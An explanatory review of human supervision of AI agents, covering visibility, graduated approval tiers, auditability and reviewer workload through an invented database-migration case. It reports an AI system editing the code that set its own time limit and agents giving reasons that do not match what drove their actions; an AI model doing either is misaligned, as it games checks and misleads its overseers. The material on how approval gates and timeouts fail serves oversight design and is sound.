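# Human supervision of AI agents that act: gaps in visibility, graduated control and auditability

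## What it takes to supervise agents that act

Human supervision of AI agents is the work people do to direct, watch, correct and check AI systems that act on their behalf. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as files, browsers and databases. A chatbot produces text that a person decides how to use, whereas an agent can take actions itself, such as deleting a file. People now give agents long software, research and office tasks, often running several agents at once, and the person who set a task usually also has to notice when it goes wrong.

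Reviews of human supervision of AI agents tend to agree that supervisors cannot see enough of what agents do, have too few options between letting an agent run and stopping it, and cannot reconstruct afterwards what happened. These problems are plausible, but it is less clear that they are the main ones. A supervisor with a good display may still lack the attention to watch it, the skill to judge the work, or the authority to stop the agent. Some harm also depends less on who is watching than on whether anything limits what the agent can do.

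### From a goal to an action

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes how an agent gets from an instruction to an effect. The user states a goal in plain language. A large language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and an action layer executes them with tools, memory and outside services. The plan is rarely final. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a loop in which the model infers a next step, uses a tool, receives the result and uses it to choose the following step. A run is one pass from instruction to result, and a trace is the step-by-step record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results.

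Someone who gives an agent a goal hands over both the labour and what Passi and Singh call discretion, the judgement about how to do the job. They call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Their example is The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

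An invented example shows the same gap in more routine work. A company wants to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The supervisor types, "Move all customer records across and make sure the data is clean." An orchestrator, the program or lead agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their work, gives the job to three subagents. One builds the tables in the new database, one cleans the old records, and one copies the cleaned records over and checks the count. The cleaning subagent finds 1,900 pairs of records with the same name and postal address, classifies them as duplicates and deletes one record of each pair from the old database. Most are duplicates, but about 300 of the pairs belong to a parent and child who share a name and a house.

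The instruction neither mentioned deletion nor ruled it out. In its plan, the agent interpreted "clean" as "remove duplicates", and when it carried out the plan, it treated entries with the same name and address as duplicates.

Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a configured system of four parts: the model, the harness (the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and approval gates), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates the work. The model only proposes actions, which the harness can block or the environment can reject. For example, a database account without permission to delete prevents deletions even if the model ignores an instruction to be careful with them.

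### What an orchestrator adds

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents delegate, describes the arrangement that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support. Only the main agent can create subagents. It splits the task and launches one or more subagents together, in what the paper calls a wave. Each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), with its own prompt and a short list of permitted tools, and returns a summary. Work that can run in parallel finishes sooner, and the main agent's context does not fill up with search results. In the paper's test set-up, up to 128 subagents could run at once with a limit of 100 steps each, so one wave could in principle produce 12,800 steps.

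Isolating subagents keeps the main agent's context tidy but also hides their work. Anthropic's developer documentation explains that a subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent and that only its final message returns to the parent. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design for personal agents with the same property, and argues that an orchestrator reasons better when it receives the result without the reasoning behind it. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator never acts on the environment itself. It typically gets back a short summary, the relevant files and, if execution fails, error messages or logs.

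In the database case, execution does not fail. The cleaning subagent reports that it removed duplicates and that 38,100 records are ready. The copying subagent copies them, counts 38,100 in the new database and reports a match. The orchestrator tells the supervisor that the migration is complete and the count is correct. All of these messages are true, and the cleaning subagent's trace may well have been saved, but nothing in the final report gives the supervisor a reason to open it.

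Information also gets lost when a lead agent passes work down to subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them midway, so a person who dealt only with the lead agent presumably could not either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to failures that arise when one agent does not pass on, or does not ask for, something another needed. The copying subagent, which never received the figure of 40,000, is an example.

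Boundaries also matter when agents work in parallel. In the project behind *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), agents write machine-checkable proofs, and subagents running in parallel edit separate files by a convention that nothing enforces. A supervisor who reads in a plan that each subagent will keep to its own tables would want to know whether anything enforces that separation.

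In some systems, the lead agent does not stay in charge throughout. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, distinguishes between a manager agent, which calls specialists as tools and answers the user itself, and a handoff, which gives a specialist control of that branch of the work. After a handoff, the supervisor is overseeing a different agent, perhaps with different tools and rules. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent wherever they can, because splitting too early creates more prompts, more traces and "more approval surfaces", all of which a supervisor has to keep up with.

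### Visibility, graduated control, auditability, intervention

Visibility is how well a supervisor can tell, in time to act, which agents are running, what they are doing and which of their actions matter. Auditability is how well someone other than the agent can establish afterwards what happened, which agent did it, on whose authority and why. A system can have either without the other, although people often treat both as one thing called transparency.

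Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five agents, in which the agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. A reader could finish the log in about half an hour and might learn a good deal from it, though Passi and Singh doubt that such logs reveal why an agent chose one tool over another. Nobody could have followed the exchange as it happened, so the log provides some auditability but no visibility.

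In the reverse case, the supervisor has a live display but no stored record. Anthropic describes Claude Code's agent view as a screen where a person can dispatch background sessions, check their status at a glance and step in. Suppose the database supervisor had a similar screen that kept no history. She might see the count of deleted records climb and stop the run. If a customer complained a week later, she could not show which records the agent had deleted or under what rule.

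Graduated control is a range of permissions and interventions between full freedom and a full stop, matched to the risk of each action. With only a stop button, a supervisor who has a mild doubt about the cleaning must either ignore the doubt or halt all three subagents, including the one harmlessly building tables, and perhaps leave the records half copied. With graduated control, she could pause one subagent, or could have set its permissions beforehand so that it could read anything but delete nothing.

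Intervention is the act of pausing, redirecting, reversing or stopping an agent. Control covers what a supervisor is able to do, including setting limits that work when nobody is present. According to Passi and Singh, intervention also depends on knowledge and observation, and a pause button is of little use to a supervisor who cannot tell when to press it.

Before the deletion, the supervisor needed a plan that contained the word "delete" and defined what counts as a duplicate. Approving the plan as it stood would have changed nothing. Zhu and Cai make the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command. Limiting the agent to read-only access to the old database would have helped more, because the agent would then have cleaned a copy. The supervisor also needed to know that some of the company's customers share a name and an address,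 which no interface supplies.

Whether a supervisor can intervene during the deletion depends largely on its speed. If the subagent works through the pairs one at a time for ten minutes, a prominent signal and a way to pause that subagent would save most of the 300 customers' records. If it sends a single command, the records are gone before a screen refreshes. In that case, only a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve a particular action beforehand, comes early enough, and it helps only if it shows the number of records, the matching rule and whether anyone can undo the step. Asking for approval after an irreversible action is, in Zhu and Cai's words, "notification rather than control".

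Afterwards she needs the list of deleted records, the rule, the subagent that applied it and the instruction it was acting on. Claude Code's subagents can have independent permissions, but if all three subagents in the example log in under the supervisor's own account, the database's log will list every deletion under her name and won't show which subagent made it. Asking the subagent for its reasons is a weak substitute because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents can give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. Even a complete log of the deletions can't restore the records, so she also needs a backup of their contents.

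### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of supervision usually include the phrase "human in the loop", which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three sources. In aviation, the person prevents harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback from which a system learns. An agent's user can end up in all three roles while also trying to do their own work.

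Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but they could prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They cite a well-known scale of automation on which, at one level, the computer acts if the human approves and, at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the supervisor is at lunch, a system at the second level would go ahead and affect 300 customers, while one at the first would wait for approval, even though the difference between the levels can look slight.

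The same person can be in the loop for one process and on the loop for another. If the orchestrator had to wait for the supervisor to approve its plan, she was in the loop for the plan. If the subagents then ran on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking about each action, she was at most on the loop for the deletion. A single fast command would have left her no useful chance to intervene. Baum and Laux make a similar point about emergency braking in a self-driving car, which happens too fast for a human to correct, though a human can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

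Baum and Laux therefore distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop work by timing. Synchronous supervision can change an output before it takes effect, asynchronous supervision reviews logs and changes how the system behaves next time, and anticipatory supervision sets boundaries in advance. A review can be synchronous even after a long delay. If the database held every deletion until a morning review, for example, that review would be synchronous because the deletions would not yet have taken effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the scheme to agents in less critical, everyday tasks. The scheme also fits the vocabulary above fairly well, since watching in real time needs visibility, later review needs auditability, and setting boundaries in advance is one half of graduated control. Baum and Laux suggest that setting boundaries may still work for agents that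 are too fast and opaque to watch, but they leave that idea to later work.

A person can be in the loop without paying attention. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts, most of them harmless, and automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but is not an overseer. They reserve "oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared and able to step in. The distinction matters legally in the European Union, where rubber-stamp approval might satisfy the wording of a data-protection rule against decisions based solely on automated processing, but not the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, for any mechanism through which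 people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. "Supervision" is the safer general term because it does not imply that the supervision is effective.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of what people say about these gaps comes from secondary research, which synthesizes other people's studies rather than reporting new observations. Zhu and Cai's review, for example, covers literature up to 31 August 2026. They chose representative work instead of counting everything, so they make no claim about how common any feature is. A synthesis can show where separate lines of work agree, but it is no sounder than the studies it draws on. When several reviews draw on the same few papers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

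The other kinds of evidence have different limitations. Theory gives reasons why a gap should matter, without showing that it does. Product documentation establishes that a company offers a control, but, as Zhu and Cai insist, availability is not evidence of reliability. Studies of run records examine what agents did and what their traces leave out. Experiments measure how many of an agent's mistakes people catch, usually in short tasks that are not the participants' own. Interviews and fieldwork come closer to real work but involve few people. Usage data can cover enormous numbers of approvals and interruptions, but a count of approvals does not show how many were right. Surveys record what organisations report about themselves. Incidents show in detail that a particular failure can happen, but very little about how often it does, since the public ones are those that somebody noticed and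 chose to disclose.

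## Why reviews and theory single out visibility and control

A supervisor can prevent harm only if she steps in in time, which requires noticing the problem and having a suitable way to act on it. Current agent systems give her permission prompts and a stop button, but little help in noticing problems and few ways to act short of stopping the agent. Better visibility and finer control should therefore prevent the most harm.

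The argument assumes that human intervention helps, and some evidence supports this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems (Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI) in which agents that people could review and steer outperformed fully autonomous ones. Better task performance doesn't necessarily mean less harm, but a person who can rescue a failing task can presumably also prevent some damage.

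The argument also assumes that supervisors with better visibility and control would use them well. The rival diagnoses are mostly objections to this assumption.

### Which harms leave time to intervene

Late intervention is sometimes good enough, because for reversible harms a good record and a way to undo the action matter more than speed. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of banks, which stop some fraud as it happens and catch other cases afterwards, in time to reverse the transaction. If the company in the database example had kept a full backup, it could have discovered the 300 wrongly deleted customers a week later and still restored most of what it lost.

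Other harms happen before a supervisor can notice the problem, understand it and act on it. Manheim and Homewood call this a speed mismatch. One of their examples is a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. A single command that deletes 1,900 records poses the same problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents and subagents that interact at superhuman speed, and questions whether emergency kill switches and rollbacks will always work on them.

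Watching in real time is therefore most useful for harms that are slow enough to interrupt but hard to reverse. Preventing faster harms requires limits set before the agent starts. The case for better live displays depends heavily on how many of the harms agents cause are slow enough to interrupt, which is an empirical question.

### What a supervisor needs in order to notice

Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective supervision. Knowledge is what the user understands about the agent's abilities, limits and likely failures. Observation means seeing and interpreting the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output. Control means directing how the agent works, for instance by limiting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions. Intervention must come before errors compound, and it depends on the other three.

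Observation is close to visibility, while control and intervention together roughly make up graduated control. Knowledge is missing from the usual list of gaps. In the database example, it would include knowing that an agent told to "clean" data may delete some. Manheim and Homewood explain that knowledge matters because a reviewer may miss an error either through a slip or because she lacks the understanding to recognise that kind of error. Further review can catch a slip, but it can't make up for the missing understanding.

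Passi and Singh ask builders for "actionable" transparency rather than more information of every kind, meaning a few cues, chosen for the task and the user, that reveal a failure while there is still time to act. They point out that a scrolling log of an agent's tool calls is easy to build but does little to help a user see that the agent has kept a false result from one of those calls. They expect real-time monitoring to be exceptionally difficult even with good cues, because the plan and the context keep changing while the user tries to interpret them.

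The philosophical paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens, which covers control and intervention. Epistemic access is sufficient understanding of the situation, which covers knowledge and observation. Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart in Passi and Singh's four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, explains self-control as acting autonomously and staying attentive. Fitting intentions include being willing to make the effort.

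On this account, perfect visibility and control would meet only two of the four conditions. A supervisor who had both but was exhausted, or didn't care whether the migration went well, would still not be effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also suggests that self-control often has to come first, since a person who lacks it may be unable to use the access and power they nominally have. Because the paper analyzes what "effective" means, it can't establish which condition real supervisors most often lack.

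### Whether builders neglect observation

Passi and Singh find that builders of the agent systems they have observed most often emphasise intervention, and at times control, while giving less weight to knowledge and observation. They say this is because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done, and because the market rewards agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect. As an example, they quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission for consequential actions and users can interrupt it.

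The technical paper *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reaches a similar view about systems in which a controller splits up a task and assigns the parts to specialised agents. It argues that a lack of transparency makes failures hard to diagnose and targeted corrections hard to apply. It proposes letting the person and the model work on the plan together, with a choice of how much of the plan the person changes and at what level of detail. This treats visibility and graduated control as one problem, since a person can't correct one part of a plan without seeing which part is wrong.

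The claim that builders emphasise intervention needs some care. Passi and Singh acknowledge that agent interfaces commonly include plan previews, live plan panes and views of the agent's context. They argue that this raw information doesn't amount to understanding, which is a matter of degree and harder to check than whether a feature exists. They also say that many systems lean towards auditing after the fact, which seems to conflict with an emphasis on intervention. Both can be true if most of that auditing is checking the final output, which they consider potentially the shallowest form.

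Their fieldwork also supports some parts of the framework better than others. The laboratory team they studied runs agents on benchmark tasks and examines the outputs and traces afterwards, without watching the agents continuously. Studying this team is therefore more useful for learning how hard it is to reconstruct a run than for learning what people miss during one.

### Control without oversight, and oversight without control

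Manheim and Homewood draw the boundaries differently. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs, such as a sandbox, a rule that blocks an action or a person who can shut the system down. They use "oversight" for policy and governance work, or work done after the fact, such as audits, accident reports and liability for harm. Live monitoring by a person falls near the boundary, since it counts as active oversight but prevents harm only by triggering control.

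Manheim and Homewood conclude from this that oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control. An alarm that detects unusual deletions saves no records unless a person or program can stop the deletions. Oversight without control can still give managers a reason to reduce risks, help a company avoid repeating a failure and warn other companies. Because these benefits depend on people finding out about failures, Manheim and Homewood see a strong case against undisclosed accidents and no-fault settlements.

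Control can work without a person watching, but only if designers can specify the limits in advance for every situation that matters. Engineers can do this for a fuel pump, but nobody can do it fully for an agent that accepts any goal a user can put into words. In the database example, software can enforce "this account may not delete anything" without anyone watching, but not "delete only true duplicates", because deciding what counts as a true duplicate is the difficult part of the job. Limits can also stop working when the use of a system changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain and is then used to transport children.

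Where nothing better exists, they suggest a crude measure of supervision that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. In an invented example, a company's supervision covers 90 per cent of its agents' harmful actions, and people detect half of those covered and put right 60 per cent of those detected. Supervision then deals with 27 per cent of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the only remedy were a stop button that usually came too late, and remediation fell to 10 per cent, even perfect detection would deal with only 9 per cent. Closing only one of the gaps in visibility and control may therefore achieve little, so it is best to close them together.

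Manheim and Homewood are more pessimistic than most advocates of better displays. They treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of all oversight and doubt that people always have it. They think real-time oversight of code written by a language model isn't meaningful, because even a system's own developers often don't understand the effects of a change. A company may therefore have to accept that it can't adequately supervise a particular system, whatever it adds to the interface. Their paper is a literature review and a framework, with no new data, and many of its examples come from narrow engineered systems such as infusion pumps and flight guidance. Their claim about code is a judgement from July 2025 that experiments could test.

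### The supervisor who gets worse at supervising

Another diagnosis is that the problem lies in how supervision affects people. Its classic source is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

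Attention fails first. She cited laboratory vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Skill fades more slowly, but an experienced operator who spends years monitoring may be inexperienced by the time he has to take over, which happens when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is at its hardest. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form one, but someone who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

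Bainbridge thought that better displays mostly move the problem. Operators won't watch a screen for a failure that almost never happens, and a computer that can work out the correct values for the screen could do the monitoring itself. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

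Bainbridge rejected systems whose safety depends on a person noticing a rare event on a screen, but none of this is an argument against visibility itself. She recommended automatic alarms, which resemble the selective cues that Passi and Singh want, along with regular practice at the manual task and automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to judge a stream of plans, tool calls and approval requests on top of their own work. Approval fatigue sets in, and the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept the user skilled enough to judge it. Newcomers may never acquire that skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion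 piece, makes the same point about practice and argues that the problem exists from the first day of deployment.

Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk and do not claim to have measured. If developers treat a user's approvals as signs of success and train on them, hasty approvals from tired users would reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making later versions of the agent harder to review.

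They also accept that better tools are necessary, but argue that tools and transparency will not be enough. Explanations can be wrong, can anchor a user on the agent's view, and draw on the same attention and judgement that long use of AI weakens. More visibility could therefore make the outcome slightly worse. Using the invented figures above, if a fuller display raised coverage from 90 to 100 per cent but lowered detection from 50 to 40 per cent because people had more to read, supervision would deal with 24 per cent of harmful actions instead of 27.

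It is uncertain how far this argument applies to agents. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the pilot works out what is going on, but many office and software agents can wait an hour with little harm while their supervisor does so. Agents probably also make mistakes more often than a mature industrial controller, so a person watching them has more to notice. This advantage shrinks as agents improve. Passi and Singh note that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user grows complacent.

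The evidence is also less direct than the slogan implies. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on other people's findings, including research on older kinds of automation, a study that recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays with a language model, and programmers' complaints about their own flagging attention. Much of this evidence is about using AI rather than supervising it. Someone who no longer writes code may lose the skill whether or not they review what the agent writes. The most relevant study would follow people who supervise agents for months and measure whether they catch fewer mistakes at the end than at the start. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on cognitive degradation in different settings.

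### Authority, time and blame

A supervisor may see and understand a problem and have a working pause button, but not press it because her manager expects the migration to finish by noon. Passi and Singh argue that organisations often make users responsible for agents without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. Changing the interface would not supply either. Passi and Singh want each organisation to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest its output, and to treat supervision as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload.

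The best-known concept in this area comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and harms the person.

Elish develops the idea from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, cooling water drained through a relief valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors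 on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The aircraft's controls allowed two pilots to push in opposite directions without either feeling it.

These cases don't support blaming missing authority alone. Elish writes that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked both information and authority, and the missing indicator is a clear visibility failure. In her view, the Air France pilots had enough information, but the system had in many ways left them unable to act on it. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that largely fly themselves, which fits Bainbridge's account of fading skill. Because these accidents had several causes, they can illustrate every diagnosis without showing which matters most.

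Elish establishes only how the public, mainly in the United States, allocates blame, and she leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and there had been months of inquiry before the accidents became public.

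OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposes that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. This works only if the accountable party could have prevented the harm. A company that blames a supervisor who had no power to stop the agent gives the incentive to someone who cannot act on it. The proposal does not require blaming the supervisor, since the accountable entity could be the company.

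A little experimental evidence suggests that a lack of choice changes how supervisors see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. People who feel this way might also watch less carefully, but these findings are about perceived responsibility, not how well people catch errors.

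The Tech Policy Press commentary *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that current rules deal with individual operations, and that nobody has asked the industry to show that its permissions hold at the level of outcomes. In the database example, the subagent had permission to delete records, so each deletion was allowed, but nobody had agreed to lose 300 customers. The commentary adds that the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify the level at which oversight must operate.

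### Observations that would separate the diagnoses

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight of AI agents is either largely conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The competing diagnoses also overlap in authorship. Samir Passi is an author of both the primer with the four conditions and the position paper on degraded overseers, so where the two papers agree, they don't independently confirm each other.

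Studies would provide better evidence if they measured how well supervision works, not just whether an approval button exists. Zhu and Cai recommend measuring detection, the quality and speed of interventions, the supervisor's mental load and how well things recover afterwards. Such results could distinguish between the diagnoses.

| Main problem | Observations in its favour | Observations against it |
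|---|---|---|
| Visibility | People catch more mistakes when a display highlights the relevant action, with task and time unchanged | People miss problems that are already plain on the screen |
| Control | People notice a problem but let it pass because their only option is a full stop | People have finer controls and ignore them |
| Attention | Detection falls over a long session or as prompts multiply | Detection holds steady through long sessions |
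| Knowledge and skill | Experts catch what novices miss on the same screen, and detection falls after months without practice | Experience and training make no difference |
| Authority and time | People recognise a problem but lack permission or time to act | People with full authority and ample time do no better |
| Containment | Harm arrives before anyone could react, and a fixed limit would have blocked it | The harmful action needed only permissions that the task itself required |

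Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, as a sign of waning attention. But the same pattern would appear if the agent had become more reliable and its user had rightly learned to trust it. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work, which distinguishes the two cases because a user with well-placed trust should still catch a reasonable share of those errors.

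In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants tested the agent's work and looked over its results, but none of these checks gave them what they needed to spot a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. This is hard to explain by inattention alone. It suggests a lack of knowledge, since participants apparently didn't realise that their checks couldn't support their conclusions. The result doesn't settle the diagnosis, however, because an advocate of visibility could reply that a good display would have shown them this.

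## What agent products let a supervisor permit, limit and stop

If supervisors let problems pass because their only option is a full stop, they need more controls, and many agent products already offer some. Product documentation shows which actions a person can permit, restrict or interrupt, and what an agent does by default. Some weaknesses of these controls are also visible there.

### Sorting actions into tiers

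Graduated control starts with a list of the actions an agent could take. The list should be based on the agent's tools, because the task description leaves out too many of those actions. In the database example, an agent with an ordinary account could delete records or export the whole customer list, though the instruction mentions neither.

The next step is to rate each action. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, rates actions by impact and reversibility. It also helps to consider how soon someone would notice an error, since a reversible mistake becomes permanent if the last good backup expires first.

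The ratings determine how much human involvement each action gets. AWS defines three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent simply takes them. Notify actions carry medium risk, and the agent takes them while making an operator aware. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and the agent waits for explicit permission. For the database migration, the result might look like this:

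| Action | Impact | Can someone undo it? | When an error would show | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create tables in the new database | Low | Yes | Within minutes, when copying fails | Autonomous |
| Copy cleaned records across | Medium | Yes, while the old database still exists | Within hours, at the record count | Notify |
| Delete suspected duplicates | High | Only from a backup | Weeks later, when a customer complains | Approve |
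| Export the customer list | High | No, once somebody has downloaded it | Possibly never | Forbid |

Some products provide the fourth tier that the last row needs. In Claude Code, a user can write "deny" rules for particular tools. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, these rules apply in every mode, including the one that otherwise skips permission checks.

Software has to enforce the tiers, because an agent may ignore an instruction. AWS advises customers to write the tiers as policies that a gateway checks before the agent can act. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program enforces the permission rules, so an instruction in the prompt doesn't change what the program allows.

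When an action needs approval, AWS wants the request to include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the run's history.

### When nobody answers

An approval rule also has to cover what happens when the reviewer is unavailable. AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts as a common mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default.

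HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* uses factory examples to explain how an agent builder sorts actions into three "lanes". In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. In the supervised lane, meant for reversible actions such as adjusting an alarm threshold, it asks and waits, and if nobody replies, it does whatever the settings specify. In the controlled lane, meant for actions such as deleting records, it acts only after a person approves. A new agent asks for no approval until someone configures these lanes.

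The description of the controlled lane conflicts with the product's built-in fallback. When no other timeout setting exists, the fallback is "Continue" after five minutes, so the agent executes the action as if a person had approved it. HiveMQ recommends setting "reject" explicitly for controlled actions, and its sample configuration does so. If a customer puts deletions in the controlled lane but forgets that setting, the lane's description implies that an unanswered request blocks the deletion, while the documented order of fallbacks implies that the deletion goes ahead. The customer would have to test the product to find out which happens.

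Refusing an agent's request when nobody answers isn't always the safe choice. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line because a measurement has failed its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running. Stopping could be safer, depending on what the line makes and what has gone wrong.

For agents that run overnight, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, limiting runs to staffed hours, or, for actions that can tolerate an unapproved run, using a short timeout followed by "continue". In Baum and Laux's terms, the third option moves the supervisor from in the loop to at most on the loop. The wording of a request can hide this shift. HiveMQ's sample request for a supervised change reads "I adjusted the threshold", although the agent is still waiting for a reply. A busy operator could mistake this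 for a report of a completed change and set it aside, and five minutes later the agent would make the change.

The final step in graduated control is to tighten permissions after a failure. If the cleaning subagent merges a parent with a child, for example, the company could require approval for every merge until someone has corrected the matching rule and tested it on a sample. AWS's guidance on tiers doesn't include this step. HiveMQ suggests relaxing the controls on high-risk actions once an agent has a long record that the customer trusts, but gives no rule for tightening them if the agent loses that trust.

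### How many agents one person can review

Frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, as HiveMQ warns, but even a perfectly attentive reviewer has only 60 minutes in an hour. This sets a limit that is easy to calculate:

agents per reviewer = 3,600 ÷ (actions per agent per hour × share needing review × seconds per review)

Suppose each agent takes 30 actions an hour and a person spends 20 seconds checking each action. Each agent then needs ten minutes of checking an hour, so one person can check six agents. If tiers reduce the share of actions that need approval to a tenth, but each of these harder cases takes two minutes, each agent needs six minutes an hour and one person can check ten.

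Reviewing 90 per cent fewer actions per agent therefore raises capacity by only two-thirds, because each review takes six times as long. If the reviewer still spent 20 seconds on each approval, the formula would give 60 agents, so she would be strongly tempted to rush. With six agents, she checked all 180 actions an hour. With ten, she checks 30 and the other 270 go ahead without her, so the arrangement depends on those actions having been correctly sorted into the lower tiers.

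Both limits assume that the reviewer does nothing else and that requests arrive at a steady pace. If she spends half of each hour on her own work, the limits fall to three and five. If requests arrive at random and the agents carry on with other work while they wait, a queue forms well before the limit. With two-minute reviews, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of four minutes for eight agents and nine minutes for nine. If the system defaults to "continue" after five minutes, many of those actions would go ahead before anyone reviewed them. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would at least reveal the problem.

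Subagents also add to reviewers' workload. Ding and colleagues allowed 128 parallel subagents in their test set-up. If each needed three approvals an hour, they would keep about 13 reviewers fully occupied.

### Levels of autonomy

Tiers apply to single actions, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a working paper by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), classifies a whole agent by the role its user plays. The paper illustrates the levels with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

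At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and asks the agent for help, such as a summary. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, can edit the agent's plan directly and can take over its part at any time. At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a consultant who can pause it, comment and ask it to redo a step, but may be unable to take over. At level 4, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or reaches a consequential action, such as one the user listed beforehand. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and whose only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

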